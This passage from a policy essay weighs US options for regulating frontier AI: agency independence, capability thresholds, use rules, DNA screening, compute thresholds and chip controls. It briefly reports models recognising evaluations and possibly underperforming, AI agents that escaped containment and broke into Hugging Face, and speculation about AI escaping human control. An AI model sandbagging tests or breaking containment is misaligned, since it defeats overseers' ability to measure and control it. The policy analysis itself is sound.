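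The reasoning would almost certainly cover an AI regulator. The Court held that an agency exercises executive power when it issues binding regulations, decides cases against private parties or sues in federal court for the government, and that the president must control anyone who exercises that power. A regulator with the powers that supporters want would do all three. On the same day, in *Trump v. Cook*, the Court upheld the protection for governors of the Federal Reserve, the central bank, because of its "distinct historical tradition", which a new AI agency would lack. Congress may still create independent bodies to help with its own work, according to a passage of the judgment quoted in Democracy Docket's *Shattering decades of precedent, Supreme Court expands Trump’s dismissal powers*. A body that studied frontier AI and advised Congress might therefore qualify, but it could not enforce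 anything.

A president who wanted faster AI development could use this control to fire a commissioner who delayed a model, and one who disliked a particular company could press the agency to delay only that company's models. President Trump has also fired Democratic members of the agencies that handle job discrimination and product safety, as Michigan Public's *Supreme Court cements Trump's power over agencies long considered independent* (2026) reports. CAISI has never had legal independence, and its staff have recently had to report informally to a White House office, according to PBS News' *Staff at U.S. center for AI safety* (2026). Some people would call presidential control accountability, since voters can remove a president but not a commissioner. It is a problem mainly if the agency needs people who distrust the White House to believe its safety findings.

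Congress can still require the Senate to confirm the agency's leaders, make the agency consult the public and give reasons for its rules, or stop it from acting unless enough members are present. If the agency is a commission divided between the parties, Congress could also require a supermajority, so that at least one member of the minority party would have to agree. The Congressional Research Service warns that such procedures could slow an agency or stop it from acting at all. That would be a serious problem for an agency that might have to halt a dangerous test within hours. Congress could require a supermajority only for approving models or relaxing rules, and let the agency's staff order a short emergency pause without a vote.

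Congress would also find it hard to take back the agency's powers later. Justice Gorsuch, who agreed with the majority, noted that a president would probably veto any law that did so, and Congress might then need two-thirds of both houses. This is a reason to write limits into the original law, for example by making some powers expire unless Congress renews them. It is also a reason to leave the states some authority, because their attorneys general don't answer to the president and could still act if the White House told a federal regulator not to.

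## Could the law target dangerous capabilities and uses instead?

A law's limits on a regulator work only if presidents and courts respect them, and many critics would rather not create broad authority over frontier developers at all. An agency charged with keeping frontier AI safe has to decide what "safe" means, and it can keep broadening its definition. A rule against a defined danger, such as helping amateurs make biological weapons, gives officials less discretion. A company can test its model against the rule before release, and a court can check whether officials applied the rule properly.

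The treatment of Fable 5, the Anthropic model that export controls forced off the market in June, gave these critics a good example. Londoño (2026), in *The White House’s Approach to Frontier AI Might Be Worse*, complains that nobody knows what made the model too dangerous to release or what would make it safe enough. Londoño, who works for the Cato Institute, a libertarian think tank, also opposes a formal licensing agency, which he expects to punish companies that politicians dislike and end up serving the industry. But he thinks even drug-style approval would be more predictable than what happened to Anthropic, because Congress would have defined the agency's powers and officials would have to publish their reasons.

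Sayash Kapoor and Arvind Narayanan, two computer scientists, worry more about government powers expanding. In the Knight First Amendment Institute's *Do AI Risks Require Extraordinary Government Intervention* (2026), they argue that a government that wants to stop dangerous abilities from spreading can't just restrict one company's release, since others will match the model within months. It would also have to restrict models with public weights, and perhaps approve every new release. They ask supporters of restrictions to say in advance where they would stop. Their historical examples only partly support this worry. The US government once restricted exports of encryption software and investigated a programmer for releasing some, but courts and officials eventually lifted the restrictions, so powers can shrink again, although the public may lose years of benefits first.

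The critics would instead require safeguards when a model shows a dangerous ability in tests, punish harmful uses, or protect the likely targets of an attack.

### Rules triggered by a tested capability

Legislators writing a capability rule for biological weapons would first have to specify whom the model would help, to do what, and compared with which other tools. *Harmonizing AI Safety Thresholds* (Anterola, Ball and colleagues, 2026) examines the frameworks of Anthropic, OpenAI and Google DeepMind. The companies' lower thresholds describe roughly the same danger, which is substantial help to people with little expertise or few resources.

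The definition of a threshold still matters. OpenAI compares its models with the tools available in 2021. Without a fixed date, each new model might seem to add little to those already on the market, so none would ever trigger the rule. Google measures expected harm rather than ability, so a model could reach OpenAI's threshold without reaching Google's.

A rule that names a capability can also be unclear. Anthropic has a higher threshold for significant help with weapons that could do far more damage than past catastrophes. In April 2026 it acknowledged that, read literally, the wording covers "many models already". It said it had a different risk in mind and would probably revise the text. A company can revise its own policy, but a court might have to apply a statute as written.

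The next step is to choose tests, which have to measure how much a model helps with the hardest stages of an attack. A biological attack takes several stages, and if all of them are necessary, the overall chance of success is the chances for each stage multiplied together. Suppose, with invented numbers, that a novice has an 80% chance of planning correctly and a 1% chance of managing the laboratory work, or 0.8% overall. A model that made the planning perfect would raise the overall chance to only 1%, while one that raised the chance of laboratory success to 10% would raise the overall chance to 8%. Most existing tests, however, measure knowledge and planning, where models already score close to the maximum.

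Anterola and colleagues collected results up to April 2026, before the current generation of models. The virology test in the table covers practical laboratory knowledge, and human experts score about 22% on it. The figure for Anthropic's trials is the ratio between scores for protocols people write with the model's help and without it.

| Model | Released | Virology test | Anthropic's trial | Developer's verdict on its lower threshold |
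|---|---|---|---|---|
| GPT-4o | May 2024 | about 30% | – | Not reached |
| Claude Opus 4 | May 2025 | about 35% | 1.82 | Treated as reached |
| GPT-5 | August 2025 | about 41% | – | Treated as reached |
| Claude Opus 4.5 | November 2025 | about 38% | 1.97 | Treated as reached |
| Claude Opus 4.6 | February 2026 | about 42% | Slightly less helpful than Opus 4.5 | Treated as reached |
| GPT-5.5 | April 2026 | about 52% | – | Treated as reached |

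Somebody then has to decide which result counts as reaching the threshold. Opus 4.5's ratio was 1.97, just short of the 2 that Anthropic had chosen in advance as its warning sign. But the trials were small and Anthropic gave no margins of error, so the difference may mean nothing. The virology scores are also hard to use, because nobody knows what score would show that a model could help an amateur cause an outbreak, and sophisticated biological attacks are so rare that researchers can't check their estimates against real cases. Anterola and colleagues conclude that the evidence does not yet support a numerical threshold for biological weapons.

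They think a trigger is possible for hacking, and propose a single complete run through a 32-step simulated attack on a company's network, within a fixed computing budget. In April 2026 GPT-5.5 completed the attack in two of ten attempts and Anthropic's Mythos Preview in six. OpenAI's framework required extra safeguards for its model. Anthropic's framework no longer mentioned hacking, so it required none for Mythos Preview, the stronger model. A common rule would have covered both, so the claim that capability rules are clear and testable holds up fairly well for hacking.

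### Why the test results are hard to trust

A test shows only what the testers got a model to do. If they give the model too little time or poor tools, they will underestimate what a determined user could do with it, as Anthropic found when it reviewed its own evaluations in 2024. A rule that sets a maximum score also gives the developer a reason not to test the model very hard. The law would have to specify how much effort a fair test requires, which is one reason the proposed hacking trigger includes a computing budget.

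Models increasingly recognise when someone is testing them, and may then do worse than they could. Anterola and colleagues mention this as a possible reason for the drop with Opus 4.6. The drop could also be chance, or the model could really be less useful. It isn't possible to tell which from the published results.

Results also go out of date quickly. In a 2025 experiment by the research group Active Site, AI models gave novices little advantage in laboratory work. Many people concluded that the barrier was practical skill, which a chatbot can't easily teach. Rodriguez, Mak and Admans (2026), in *Why didn’t LLMs uplift novices in the lab?*, reviewed the participants' conversations and found that the models had often given them wrong advice, whereas models from 2026 gave the right advice. This doesn't prove that a novice would succeed today, since nobody has repeated the experiment with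 the newer models. But a rule based on the 2025 result would have relied on a weakness in the models that disappeared within about a year. Jia, Bostock and Mak (2026), in *The Myth of the “Tacit Knowledge” Barrier*, also warn against relying on inexperience for security.

As a result, developers keep having to invent new tests. *Biosecurity Evals in the GPT-6.2 System Card* (Turner, 2026) reports that, for GPT-6.2, OpenAI collected 21 experimental results that academics had not yet made public, so the model could not have learned the answers in training. OpenAI also had an outside group measure how much of a simulated laboratory project the model could do by itself.

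### Safeguards and judges

The rule has to specify what a developer must do once its model reaches the threshold. The right safeguards depend on who can use the model. Anterola and colleagues argue that the same model can be too dangerous to publish openly but acceptable for customers whose identity the developer has checked. Monitoring can help too. In September 2026 Anthropic said it had blocked scientists who used Claude "in ways that could support biological weapons development" (CBS News, *Anthropic says it disrupted scientists using Claude AI*, 2026). There were five cases, and Gounder's *Anthropic report* (2026) points out that the company acted voluntarily. A rule written only around novices would have missed these scientists.

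The last step is to decide who judges the result. With evidence this ambiguous, the burden of proof matters as much as the test. The government would probably lose every case if it had to prove that a model could help a novice build a weapon, while most frontier models would already need safeguards if developers had to prove that their models could not. OpenAI and Anthropic have in effect accepted the burden themselves, since both treated models as having reached their lower thresholds without definite proof. A less cautious company would not accept it unless a judge with access to its tests could overrule it.

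### Rules on harmful uses

Supporters of use rules would regulate what people do with AI and leave its development alone. Their best argument is that a model often can't distinguish good uses from bad ones. Narayanan and Kapoor's *AI as Normal Technology* (Knight First Amendment Institute, 2025) gives the example of a persuasive email, which could be marketing or an attempt to steal a password, depending on what the sender does with it. A model that refused every such request would be useless to honest people, and criminals could still get what they wanted by splitting a task into innocent-looking parts.

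Free-market groups add an economic argument. The James Madison Institute compares a single rulebook for AI to one that covers both power stations and toasters. The International Center for Law & Economics expects rules aimed at a general-purpose technology to ban some beneficial uses and miss some harmful ones, because nobody knows yet how people will use it. In testimony at the hearing *AI at a Crossroads*, Adam Thierer contrasts an American "try-first" philosophy with a European "regulate-first" one.

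Cato's position is less absolute than this. Londoño wants Congress to pass a statute with clear criteria that apply only to significant risks, and with checks on the officials who enforce it. In the Washington Examiner, he argues that the government can work with developers through existing bodies such as NIST, without licensing. Narayanan and Kapoor generally prefer to regulate use, but they support transparency requirements for developers, mandatory incident reports and whistleblower protection.

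Use rules suit fraud, discrimination and many other present harms, where there is a person or business to punish and the victims can be compensated. They are much weaker against mass killing. Making a biological weapon is already a serious crime in the United States, and someone prepared to kill thousands of people may not care about the sentence. A use rule also can't require anything of the developer, even if the developer could have prevented the attack more easily than anyone else.

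### Protecting the targets

Narayanan and Kapoor's main alternative is resilience, a society's capacity to withstand harm and recover from it. They contrast it with nonproliferation, which limits who can get powerful AI, for example through licences or bans on open models. They consider nonproliferation brittle because it depends on controlling a few models. If thieves copy one, or cheaper training lets more people build their own, the protection fails all at once. Strengthening the defences of potential targets would work wherever the attacker's model came from, and many of these defences would also help against attacks that involve no AI.

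Their main precedent is cybersecurity. When worms spread across the internet, governments did not restrict access to computers. Companies built safer browsers and operating systems, paid people who reported flaws, and got better at distributing software updates that fixed them. Automated tools have been better than people at finding flaws for years, and defenders benefited from these tools because they had better access to their own systems than attackers did. Restricting AI could therefore deprive defenders of a tool that determined attackers would obtain anyway.

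But a patch protects only the organisations that install it. The Civitas Institute cites British government tests suggesting that attackers with little skill could use Mythos and GPT-5.5 for extensive attacks, and says that banks and hospitals are unprepared. Kapoor and Narayanan, too, expect a difficult transition for schools, hospitals and power grids, and they accept that short delays before release could give defenders time to prepare. Patching and controls on release are therefore partly complementary, since a few months' delay helps much more if somebody uses the time to repair software.

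In biology, defence can focus on a narrower point, the supply of synthetic DNA. Laboratories order this DNA from specialised suppliers or make it on benchtop machines. Screening means checking each order against known dangerous sequences and verifying who the customer is. It works whether the customer used a chatbot, a textbook or neither.

On 5 November 2026 the White House issued a policy that makes screening of DNA orders a condition of federal research money, according to *New U.S. DNA screening policy covers federal grantees. What about everyone else?* (2026), from the Nuclear Threat Initiative, a nonprofit that works on nuclear and biological threats. Researchers with federal life-science funding will have to buy synthetic DNA from certified suppliers, which must screen every order of 50 or more nucleotides (DNA's building blocks) and keep records for at least eight years. New benchtop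 DNA synthesis machines must run only jobs that an approved screening system has authorised. Violators can lose their funding and be barred from new funding for up to five years. The policy takes full effect in October 2027.

Its largest gap is that it doesn't cover privately funded buyers. It also exempts shorter sequences and machines already in use, and people can modify organisms without ordering DNA, as biosecurity experts point out in Wang (2026), *美国出台监管合成DNA的新规定*, a Chinese account of a report in *Science*. Two bills in Congress would go further. AEI's *Why Universal Gene Synthesis Screening Protects American Biotech* describes one, from Senators Tom Cotton and Amy Klobuchar, that would cover all suppliers selling to American customers and test their systems with simulated attacks.

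Support for such a law is unusually broad. FAI's *In Support of Mandatory Nucleic Acid Synthesis Screening and Recordkeeping* (2026) lists the heads of OpenAI, Anthropic, Google DeepMind and Microsoft AI among the signatories of an open letter, along with leaders of companies that make synthetic DNA. The law is convenient for AI companies to support because most of the cost would fall on others, though that isn't a reason to reject it.

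The results would also be easier to measure than those of most AI rules. *Our work to secure the bioscience supply chain* (Monrad and colleagues, 2026) sets a goal of more than 80% of suppliers screening orders and customers by 2030, and 90% identifying dangerous sequences correctly in realistic tests. Some dangerous orders would still get through, so screening needs other defences behind it. *Deterrence by Resilience* (Sherwood-Randall, McQuade and colleagues, 2026), a Harvard report, covers the biological risks of general-purpose AI models as well as screening, detection and emergency response.

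Resilience has a more basic limit if AI could escape human control. Defenders can prepare for known kinds of attack, but a system much more capable than people might find new ones. Narayanan and Kapoor regard catastrophic misalignment, in which an AI pursues harmful aims of its own, as speculative. They acknowledge that some of their proposals, such as encouraging open models, could make a superintelligent AI harder to control. *AI Is Not Normal Technology*, a reply on the forum LessWrong, rejects their premise but says their policy conclusions may be right, because defences must keep up with attackers who also have AI.

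### A model that is dangerous before release

OpenAI never planned to release the model behind most of the agents that broke into Hugging Face, so a capability test required only before release would never have applied to it. No customer was misusing the agents, and nobody had told them to attack Hugging Face, so it would have been hard to identify an offender under a law on harmful uses. LawAI (2026) notes that Meta and Britain's AI Security Institute also disclosed serious failures to contain agents that summer, so the problem is not limited to one developer.

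Better defences at the targets would have helped, but the victims Anthropic contacted had not noticed its models' intrusions. A capability rule could cover internal models if it required tests during training and secure environments for any model that reached the threshold. Someone outside the company would then need access to unannounced models, which is much of what supporters of a regulator are asking for.

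The Carnegie Endowment (2025) published a broader argument for regulating the companies. American law often does this in finance and insurance, where risky products change quickly. A bank's supervisor doesn't need a new statute for each new kind of loan. A supervisor of frontier developers could likewise examine security, testing and internal use together, along with dangers nobody had listed when Congress passed the law. This brings back the vagueness the critics object to, but a list of known capabilities would miss the unexpected ones that make frontier models hard to regulate.

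### Who would keep the rules up to date?

Rules on how AI is used have the least need for a new regulator, because police, courts and existing agencies can enforce them. Rules on dangerous capabilities need someone to replace tests that have become too easy for models, decide whether a developer tried hard enough, and judge ambiguous results. Congress can't amend a statute several times a year to do this. A contractor or private auditor could run the tests, but someone with public authority would have to set the standard and act on a failure.

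Even DNA screening, perhaps the clearest rule, needs continuing work. Under the November policy, NIST will write the standards, maintain the list of dangerous sequences and test the screening systems. These duties depend on funding, and a later president could revise the policy. NTI wants Congress to have the Commerce Department issue binding rules and review them every two years. ARI's *Recommendations to OSTP for Gene Synthesis Screening Framework* (2025) also calls for a permanent process for updating the rules without new legislation. Nor does a narrow subject rule out regulatory capture. *Nucleic acid synthesis screening at an inflection point* (Hopkins, 2026) lists it among the policy challenges for screening.

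None of these bodies would need general authority over AI. Congress could name a few dangers, such as help with biological weapons and autonomous hacking, and let a technical agency update the tests for them. The agency would have to publish its reasons, and companies could appeal. Congress would have to vote to add another danger to the list. This design would meet most of Londoño's objections, but it would make the agency slow to respond to a danger that Congress hadn't foreseen. As a compromise, the agency could collect information about any serious new ability but require safeguards only against the listed dangers.

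## Could the law target computing power, chips and data centres?

An agency limited to a few listed dangers would still have to find the models worth testing, including unannounced ones. Hardware can help, because training a frontier model takes thousands of specialised chips that somebody has to buy, house and power. Some critics of broad AI regulation would put the legal controls on this hardware and leave most of what developers do unregulated.

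### Why chips are easier to govern than software

Sastry, Heim and colleagues (2024), in *Computing Power and the Governance of Artificial Intelligence*, made the standard case for this approach. AI development needs data, algorithms and computing power, or "compute". Anyone can copy data and algorithms at almost no cost, and a government can't recall them once they are public. Chips are physical objects, which makes them easier to govern in four ways:

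- Detectability. Frontier training needs large data centres that draw a lot of power. By one estimate, only about 140 data centres with a capacity above 100 megawatts existed in 2023.
- Excludability. Whoever holds a chip can stop others from using it, and a chip that is busy with one customer's work can't do another's.
- Quantifiability. Officials can count chips and look up how fast they run.
- Concentration. When the paper appeared, Nvidia designed more than 90% of the graphics processors in data centres, the Taiwanese company TSMC made most of the world's advanced AI chips, and the Dutch company ASML was the only maker of a machine that TSMC depended on.

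Training a frontier model is also easier to detect than running one, because it uses far more chips. Barnett (2026) writes in *The Closing Window* that a frontier model may take 10,000 or 100,000 chips to train but only a few to run. A government that waits until people are using a dangerous model may have to look for it in thousands of places.

Sastry and colleagues recommended no particular law and disagreed among themselves about which measures were desirable. They warned that monitoring could expose personal data and trade secrets, and that control over chips could concentrate power. They would exempt small-scale computing, so hardware rules would miss narrow models that are dangerous despite needing little computation.

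### How a compute threshold works

Most AI laws use hardware only indirectly, through a compute threshold, an amount of training computation above which legal duties apply. A common estimate of that amount is

*C* = 6*ND*

where *N* is the number of parameters (the adjustable numbers in a model) and *D* is the number of tokens (pieces of words) in its training data. For each token, each parameter takes part in about one multiplication and one addition when the model makes a prediction. Working out how to correct the parameters takes about four more operations, for a total of six.

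Training a model with a trillion parameters (*N* = 10¹²) on 20 trillion tokens (*D* = 2 × 10¹³) therefore takes about 1.2 × 10²⁶ operations, just above the 10²⁶ threshold in the American state laws. A developer can calculate this before training starts, when there is no model to test. The formula covers only the main training run. If a model uses only some of its parameters for each token, *N* should count only those.

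But developers keep finding ways to reach the same capability with less computation. If the amount needed falls to a third of its previous level each year, a new developer could match the model in the example two years later with about 1.3 × 10²⁵ operations, roughly an eighth of the computation that triggers the law.

Threefold is now at the low end of the estimates. *International AI Safety Report 2026* (2026) cites a range of two to six times a year from a 2024 study. *A Rosetta Stone for AI Benchmarks* (2025) combined the results of many tests and got a central estimate of six, with a range from one (no improvement) to 50. Epoch AI's *The least understood driver of AI progress* (February 2026) gives a best guess of about ten, with an 80% chance that the true figure is between two and 50. MIRI's *Catch-Up Algorithmic Progress Might Actually be 60× per Year* has the highest figure, though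 the median of the same data is 16. The estimates vary so much partly because companies often don't publish how much computation they used, and because models soon reach the top score on any given test.

The table applies some of these rates to the example. The last column shows when the compute needed for the same capability would fall below the European Union's threshold of 10²⁵.

| Yearly fall in the computation needed | Needed after two years | Time until it is below 10²⁵ |
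|---|---|---|
| 3 times | 1.3 × 10²⁵ | 27 months |
| 6 times | 3.3 × 10²⁴ | 17 months |
| 10 times | 1.2 × 10²⁴ | 13 months |
| 60 times | 3.3 × 10²² | 7 months |

These figures may overstate what a small developer can do. *On the Origin of Algorithmic Progress in AI* (2025) found that much of the measured gain may come from a few changes that help large training runs more than small ones. If so, a developer training far below the computing threshold would benefit less than the average.

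The newest models still mostly exceed the threshold, because the leading companies have used efficiency gains to train on a larger scale. Training computation for the largest models has grown about fivefold a year, and *International AI Safety Report 2026* estimates that the largest runs have now probably passed 10²⁶ operations. The threshold misses models from other developers that can now reproduce older capabilities with less computation.

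### Should the line go up or down?

A fixed threshold also covers more models every year. *Trends in Frontier AI Model Count* (2025) projected that 81 models would be above 10²⁶ operations by the end of 2028, and 165 above 10²⁵. Regulators could end up overseeing many models that nobody considers frontier any more, yet miss a dangerous one below the threshold.

Whether to raise or lower the compute threshold depends on the purpose of the law. If the government mainly wants early warning of new dangers, it can monitor the few largest models and let the threshold rise. If it wants to keep a particular ability from becoming widely available, it has to lower the threshold as training gets cheaper, and the law will cover smaller and smaller companies. Barnett, who works at the Machine Intelligence Research Institute, has the second purpose in mind and concludes that governments would also have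 to restrict research that makes training more efficient. If one consumer graphics card were enough to train a catastrophically dangerous model, he expects that controlling AI through compute would probably become infeasible.

The main federal proposal, the U.S. House of Representatives' *FRONTIER Act* (2026), introduced in July, would let a Commerce Department official raise the threshold of 10²⁶ operations by regulation but not lower it. The official would have to consider gains in efficiency, which are the best reason for lowering it. The restriction appears deliberate, because the sponsors' summary, the Office of Rep. Trahan's *FRONTIER Act Section by Section* (2026), also mentions only increases. If a model trained with 5 × 10²⁵ operations turned out to help amateurs make biological weapons, Congress would have to pass another law to bring it within the definition. In September, LegiScan's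 *FRONTIER Act* page still listed only the introduced text, pending in committee.

The EU's rules are more flexible. They presume that a general-purpose model trained with more than 10²⁵ operations poses "systemic risk", and its provider must notify the Commission, evaluate the model, reduce the risks, report serious incidents and keep the model secure. The Commission can change this threshold without the full Parliament's approval, according to *Toward a Global Regime for Compute Governance* (2025). It can also classify a model as a systemic risk using other criteria, such as benchmarks, according to the law firm Fenwick's *Technological Challenges for Regulatory Thresholds of AI Compute*.

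So far this flexibility has not led to a new threshold. Bertuzzi (2025) reported in *EU countries will soon be informed on updating 'systemic' AI model threshold* that France and Germany wanted a higher one to spare local companies. LexisNexis' *EU Commission sets 2026 priorities for AI Act secondary legislation* (2026) listed a review of the threshold among the Commission's priorities for the year. But in April the Commission had still not committed to a change, although tens of models were about to cross the threshold, according to Bertuzzi's *AI model providers' outdated regulatory threshold a looming test* (2026).

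### What the number leaves out

Hooker (2024) argues in *On the Limitations of Compute Thresholds as a Governance Strategy* that computation does not track risk well enough to base a law on. She points out that none of the policies that set thresholds of 10²⁵ or 10²⁶ operations justified that number. Small models with better data and training methods routinely beat much larger ones. Aya 23 8B, for example, easily outperforms BLOOM 176B despite having 4.5% as many parameters. She proposes replacing the fixed threshold with one that adjusts automatically to cover a top percentile of each year's models, and combining compute with other measures in a risk index.

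A percentile threshold would keep up with the technology, but a developer could not be sure before training whether the law would apply. The threshold would also cover the same share of models regardless of how many were dangerous.

Another difficulty is that a model can improve after its main training run. Running it for longer on each problem lets it reason through more steps. Ord (2025), in *Inference Scaling Reshapes AI Governance*, gives the rule of thumb that each tenfold increase in the computation used to run a model is worth about 0.7 of a tenfold increase in training computation. A model trained with 10²⁴ operations and run with 10,000 times the usual computation would therefore gain 4 × 0.7 = 2.8 powers of ten and perform roughly like a model trained with 10²⁷, even though its training computation is below both the European and the American thresholds.

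This loophole has limits. Ord notes that many methods stop helping after a certain point, though developers are quickly pushing that point back. Running a model this way is also expensive. A user would either need a large cluster, which officials could detect, or could afford it only for a few important tasks, though one could be enough for a hacker.

Distillation is a more direct way around the threshold. A developer uses a large "teacher" model to produce training data for a smaller "student", which learns much of the teacher's ability with far less computation. Epoch AI describes an early case in which a student kept 97% of the performance of BERT, an older language model, with 3% of the computation. The FRONTIER Act's definition counts fine-tuning and reinforcement learning (training by trial and reward) but doesn't mention the computation that went into a teacher. A company that distilled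 a rival's frontier model might therefore have no obligations under the act.

Heim and Koessler (2024), in *Training Compute Thresholds*, accept that compute is a crude proxy for risk. They defend it as an "initial filter" for choosing which models regulators should examine, and say capability tests should then determine what safeguards a model needs. Compute is easy to measure, a developer can estimate it in advance, and a cloud provider can check it without seeing trade secrets. A compute threshold also spares small companies, because training costs rise with compute. Other measures track risk better, but officials can't use them early enough to decide which developers to watch.

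Their advice to count only the main training run has dated. They gave it because fine-tuning usually added only about 1% to the total. According to Epoch AI's *AI software progress*, GPT-5 later used less training compute than its predecessor, GPT-4.5, because OpenAI had put more effort into improving a smaller model after its main run. American legislators were therefore right to count the later stages of training too.

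Researchers still disagree about compute thresholds. *NeurIPS should lead scientific consensus on AI policy* (2025) found that some support them, some would avoid them, and others would use them only alongside measures more directly tied to risk. Much of the disagreement disappears if crossing the threshold leads only to reporting and testing, because the developer of a harmless model would then face only some paperwork. Dangerous models below the threshold would remain a serious problem, so the law also needs a way to add models that officials learn about by other means.

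### Choosing companies by size and spending

Dean Ball, a policy writer, thought President Biden's 2023 compute threshold was a plausible way to get OpenAI, Google DeepMind, Anthropic and Meta to talk to the government. But he argues in Hyperdimensional's *Decentralized Training and the Fall of Compute Thresholds* that compute thresholds would probably fail for rules that impose real costs. He later co-wrote the Carnegie Endowment's argument for regulating companies, which suggested choosing them by how much they spend on AI research and development.

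A company can train one model more cheaply, but it can't cut its whole research budget without falling behind its competitors. A spending trigger also covers everything the company does, including experiments that never become products, such as the research model behind most of the Hugging Face intrusion.

The FRONTIER Act combines the two approaches. Any company that trains a model above 10²⁶ operations is a frontier developer. The heavier duties depend on its finances over the previous three years:

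| Category | Revenue over three years | Spending on AI development over three years |
|---|---|---|
| Frontier developer | No minimum | No minimum |
| Large | More than $50 million | At least $1 billion |
| Very large | More than $5 billion | At least $10 billion |

The tiers matter because a model above the threshold can cost far less than $1 billion. If a chip capable of 10¹⁵ operations a second achieves 40% of that speed in practice and rents for $2 an hour, reaching 10²⁶ operations would cost about $140 million. The bill therefore requires relatively little of a newcomer that crosses the threshold once, and more of a company that works at the frontier all the time.

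It also combines the finances of affiliated companies, so a company could not avoid the tests by splitting in two, and it counts spending however accountants record it. But a company counts as large only if it passes both the revenue test and the spending test, so a research company that had spent $20 billion from investors and sold nothing would stay in the lowest category. California's law has a similar gap, because its heavier duties depend on revenue alone. Spending by itself would be a better test of who is building frontier models.

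A spending trigger has the opposite weakness to a compute threshold. It reliably covers big companies but misses a small one that distils or steals a capable model, and it could also cover a carmaker that spends billions on driving software. Using compute to identify frontier developers and spending to set their obligations avoids the worst of both problems, provided the regulator can also add a small company whose model proves dangerous.

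### Controls on the chips themselves

Thresholds rely on developers to report honestly. Controls on chips could catch those who don't and deny hardware to people a government doesn't trust.

Export controls are the most developed of these measures. Since October 2022 American companies have needed a licence to sell the most advanced AI chips to China. In January 2025 the Biden administration issued a much broader rule, the AI Diffusion Framework, which would have limited sales to most countries and controlled the export of some models trained with more than 10²⁶ operations. In May 2025 the Trump administration announced that it would rescind the rule. In January 2026 it also relaxed the policy towards China by beginning to consider sales of Nvidia's powerful H200 chip case by case.

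These controls aim mainly to slow foreign rivals. They place no safety duties on an American company that trains models in the United States, so they don't replace a regulator for frontier developers. They could give such a regulator more time by making it harder for foreign developers to overtake companies that have slowed down to test their models.

Smuggling weakens the controls. Running at 40% of their peak speed, 10,000 top chips from 2023 would perform 10²⁶ operations in about nine and a half months, so a hidden stock of that size could train a model above the threshold within a year. Barnett considers new chips much easier to track than those already sold, because so few factories make them.

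Location checks are meant to find chips that aren't where they should be. A server at a known location sends the chip a coded signal and times the reply. Nothing travels faster than light, so a chip that replies within 10 milliseconds can be at most 1,500 kilometres away. A smuggler can delay the reply but can't speed it up. The check shows roughly where a chip is, but not who is using it or for what. The Chip Security Act, which Senator Tom Cotton introduced in May 2025, would require location checks on exported chips. Nvidia has opposed building remote "kill switches" into its products, but in December 2025 it announced optional software that can estimate where a chip is.

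### Cloud customers and data centres

Developers can train a model on chips rented from cloud companies. A "know your customer" rule, like those for banks, would require these companies to verify who is renting large numbers of chips and to report training runs above a set size. They can estimate the computation used in a run from the number of chips, their speed and the hours of use.

The Commerce Department proposed a rule of this kind for foreign customers in January 2024, but the Biden administration did not finalize it before leaving office. California's SB 1047 would have required operators of large clusters to identify customers who rented enough computing power to train a covered model. Governor Newsom vetoed that bill, and the later SB 53 left the requirement out. In January 2026 the House of Representatives passed the Remote Access Security Act, which would let the government apply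 export controls to foreigners who use American chips over the internet.

A customer could evade such a rule by dividing a training run among ten cloud companies, each of which would see only a tenth of it. Someone would have to combine the companies' reports, and a public agency is a natural choice. The rule would also do little about companies such as Google and xAI that own large data centres. It is most useful for discovering unknown developers.

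Registering data centres would cover companies that own their chips. Biden's 2023 order required owners of very large clusters to report them to the government, and Fenwick notes that the definition included network speed as well as computing power. The order set the computing threshold at 10²⁰ operations a second, enough to reach 10²⁶ operations in under 12 days at full speed. President Trump revoked the order in January 2025. The EU requires data centres above 500 kilowatts to report their energy and water use, but the rule is meant to save energy, and the reports don't show who is training what.

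A register shows how much a company could compute, but not what it is computing. To find out, officials would need inspections or monitoring built into the hardware. Barnett wants monitoring that can distinguish training from ordinary use without being overly invasive, and he warns that someone may find ways to defeat it. Sastry and colleagues thought some of the technologies they considered still needed fundamental research. Distributed training, which spreads one run over many smaller sites, would make inspection and monitoring harder.

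Even with perfect monitoring of training, officials would have learned little about the agent incidents of 2026, because they still would not have known whether the test environments were secure. Someone with the power to question the companies would have had to find that out.

### Power, water and electricity bills

Data centres also affect people who never use AI. A new one may need power lines and power stations, and the utility may pass part of the cost on to all its customers. It may also draw on local water supplies, and its generators can pollute the air. These are present harms, and local governments can use their ordinary powers over land to address them before Congress defines a frontier model.

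Voters used those powers on 3 November 2026. CNBC counted 41 local measures on data centres in ten states, most of them meant to restrict construction, and voters sided against the industry in nearly all of them, according to Political Wire's "Voters Rebuff Data Centers in Nearly Every Ballot Measure". The industry's only win was in Harwood, North Dakota, according to Capital B's "Revolting Against Data Centers, Voters in Nearly 40 Towns Reject Projects". Opponents mentioned electricity bills, water use and air pollution.

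The results are lopsided enough to show real anger in these places, but they don't represent national opinion, since measures tend to reach the ballot where opposition is already organised. They also don't show what voters think about AI safety, because someone may object to a data centre next door and have no opinion on whether its owner should need a licence to release a model.

A bill in Congress, the Ratepayer Protection Act, would require states to consider a standard that makes data centres pay the full cost of the new power generation and transmission they need. The leaders of both parties on the House energy committee support it, according to E&E News' *House committee narrows data center energy bill*. The committee limited the bill to data centres, whereas the earlier text could have applied to any project with a peak demand of 100 megawatts or more. If the bill passes, states could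 still decline to adopt the standard.

Local restrictions could slow frontier development if enough places adopted them, but a company can usually build somewhere else. They also apply equally to careful AI developers, reckless ones and companies that only store photos. Permits could in principle give governments some leverage over safety. Ord mentions that governments could offer AI companies faster approval of power plants in return for some control over what the companies do. He expects this to become less effective if companies use more of their computation to run models, because they can spread that work over many smaller sites.

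Solving the local problems could make it harder to slow AI down. If developers paid for their own power, used less water and ran cleaner generators, many neighbours would have less reason to object, and developers could build more data centres and train larger models.

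## What would the regulators now proposed do?

Rules on chips and data centres do not specify who decides whether a finished model is safe enough to release. In the United States, the White House has been deciding this informally since June 2026. Several bills in Congress would give the decision to a regulator, but they differ on whether a company must wait for permission and how much evidence the government needs to block a release.

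### The White House's informal system

Federal agencies' reviews of new frontier models under the June executive order are voluntary, according to Roll Call's *Bipartisan AI draft proposes three-year preemption of state laws* (2026). An executive order directs federal agencies, but it can't make a private company hand over a model unless Congress has already given the president that power.

The restrictions on Anthropic's Fable 5 that month had a firmer legal basis. Export controls normally rest on the Export Control Reform Act of 2018, and officials treat giving controlled technology to a foreigner inside the United States as an export. A rule that formally applied only to foreign nationals could therefore take a model off the market, presumably because a company with so many customers can't easily check their nationalities. The act also exempts export decisions from the ordinary law on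 judicial review, so a company has little chance of challenging them in court.

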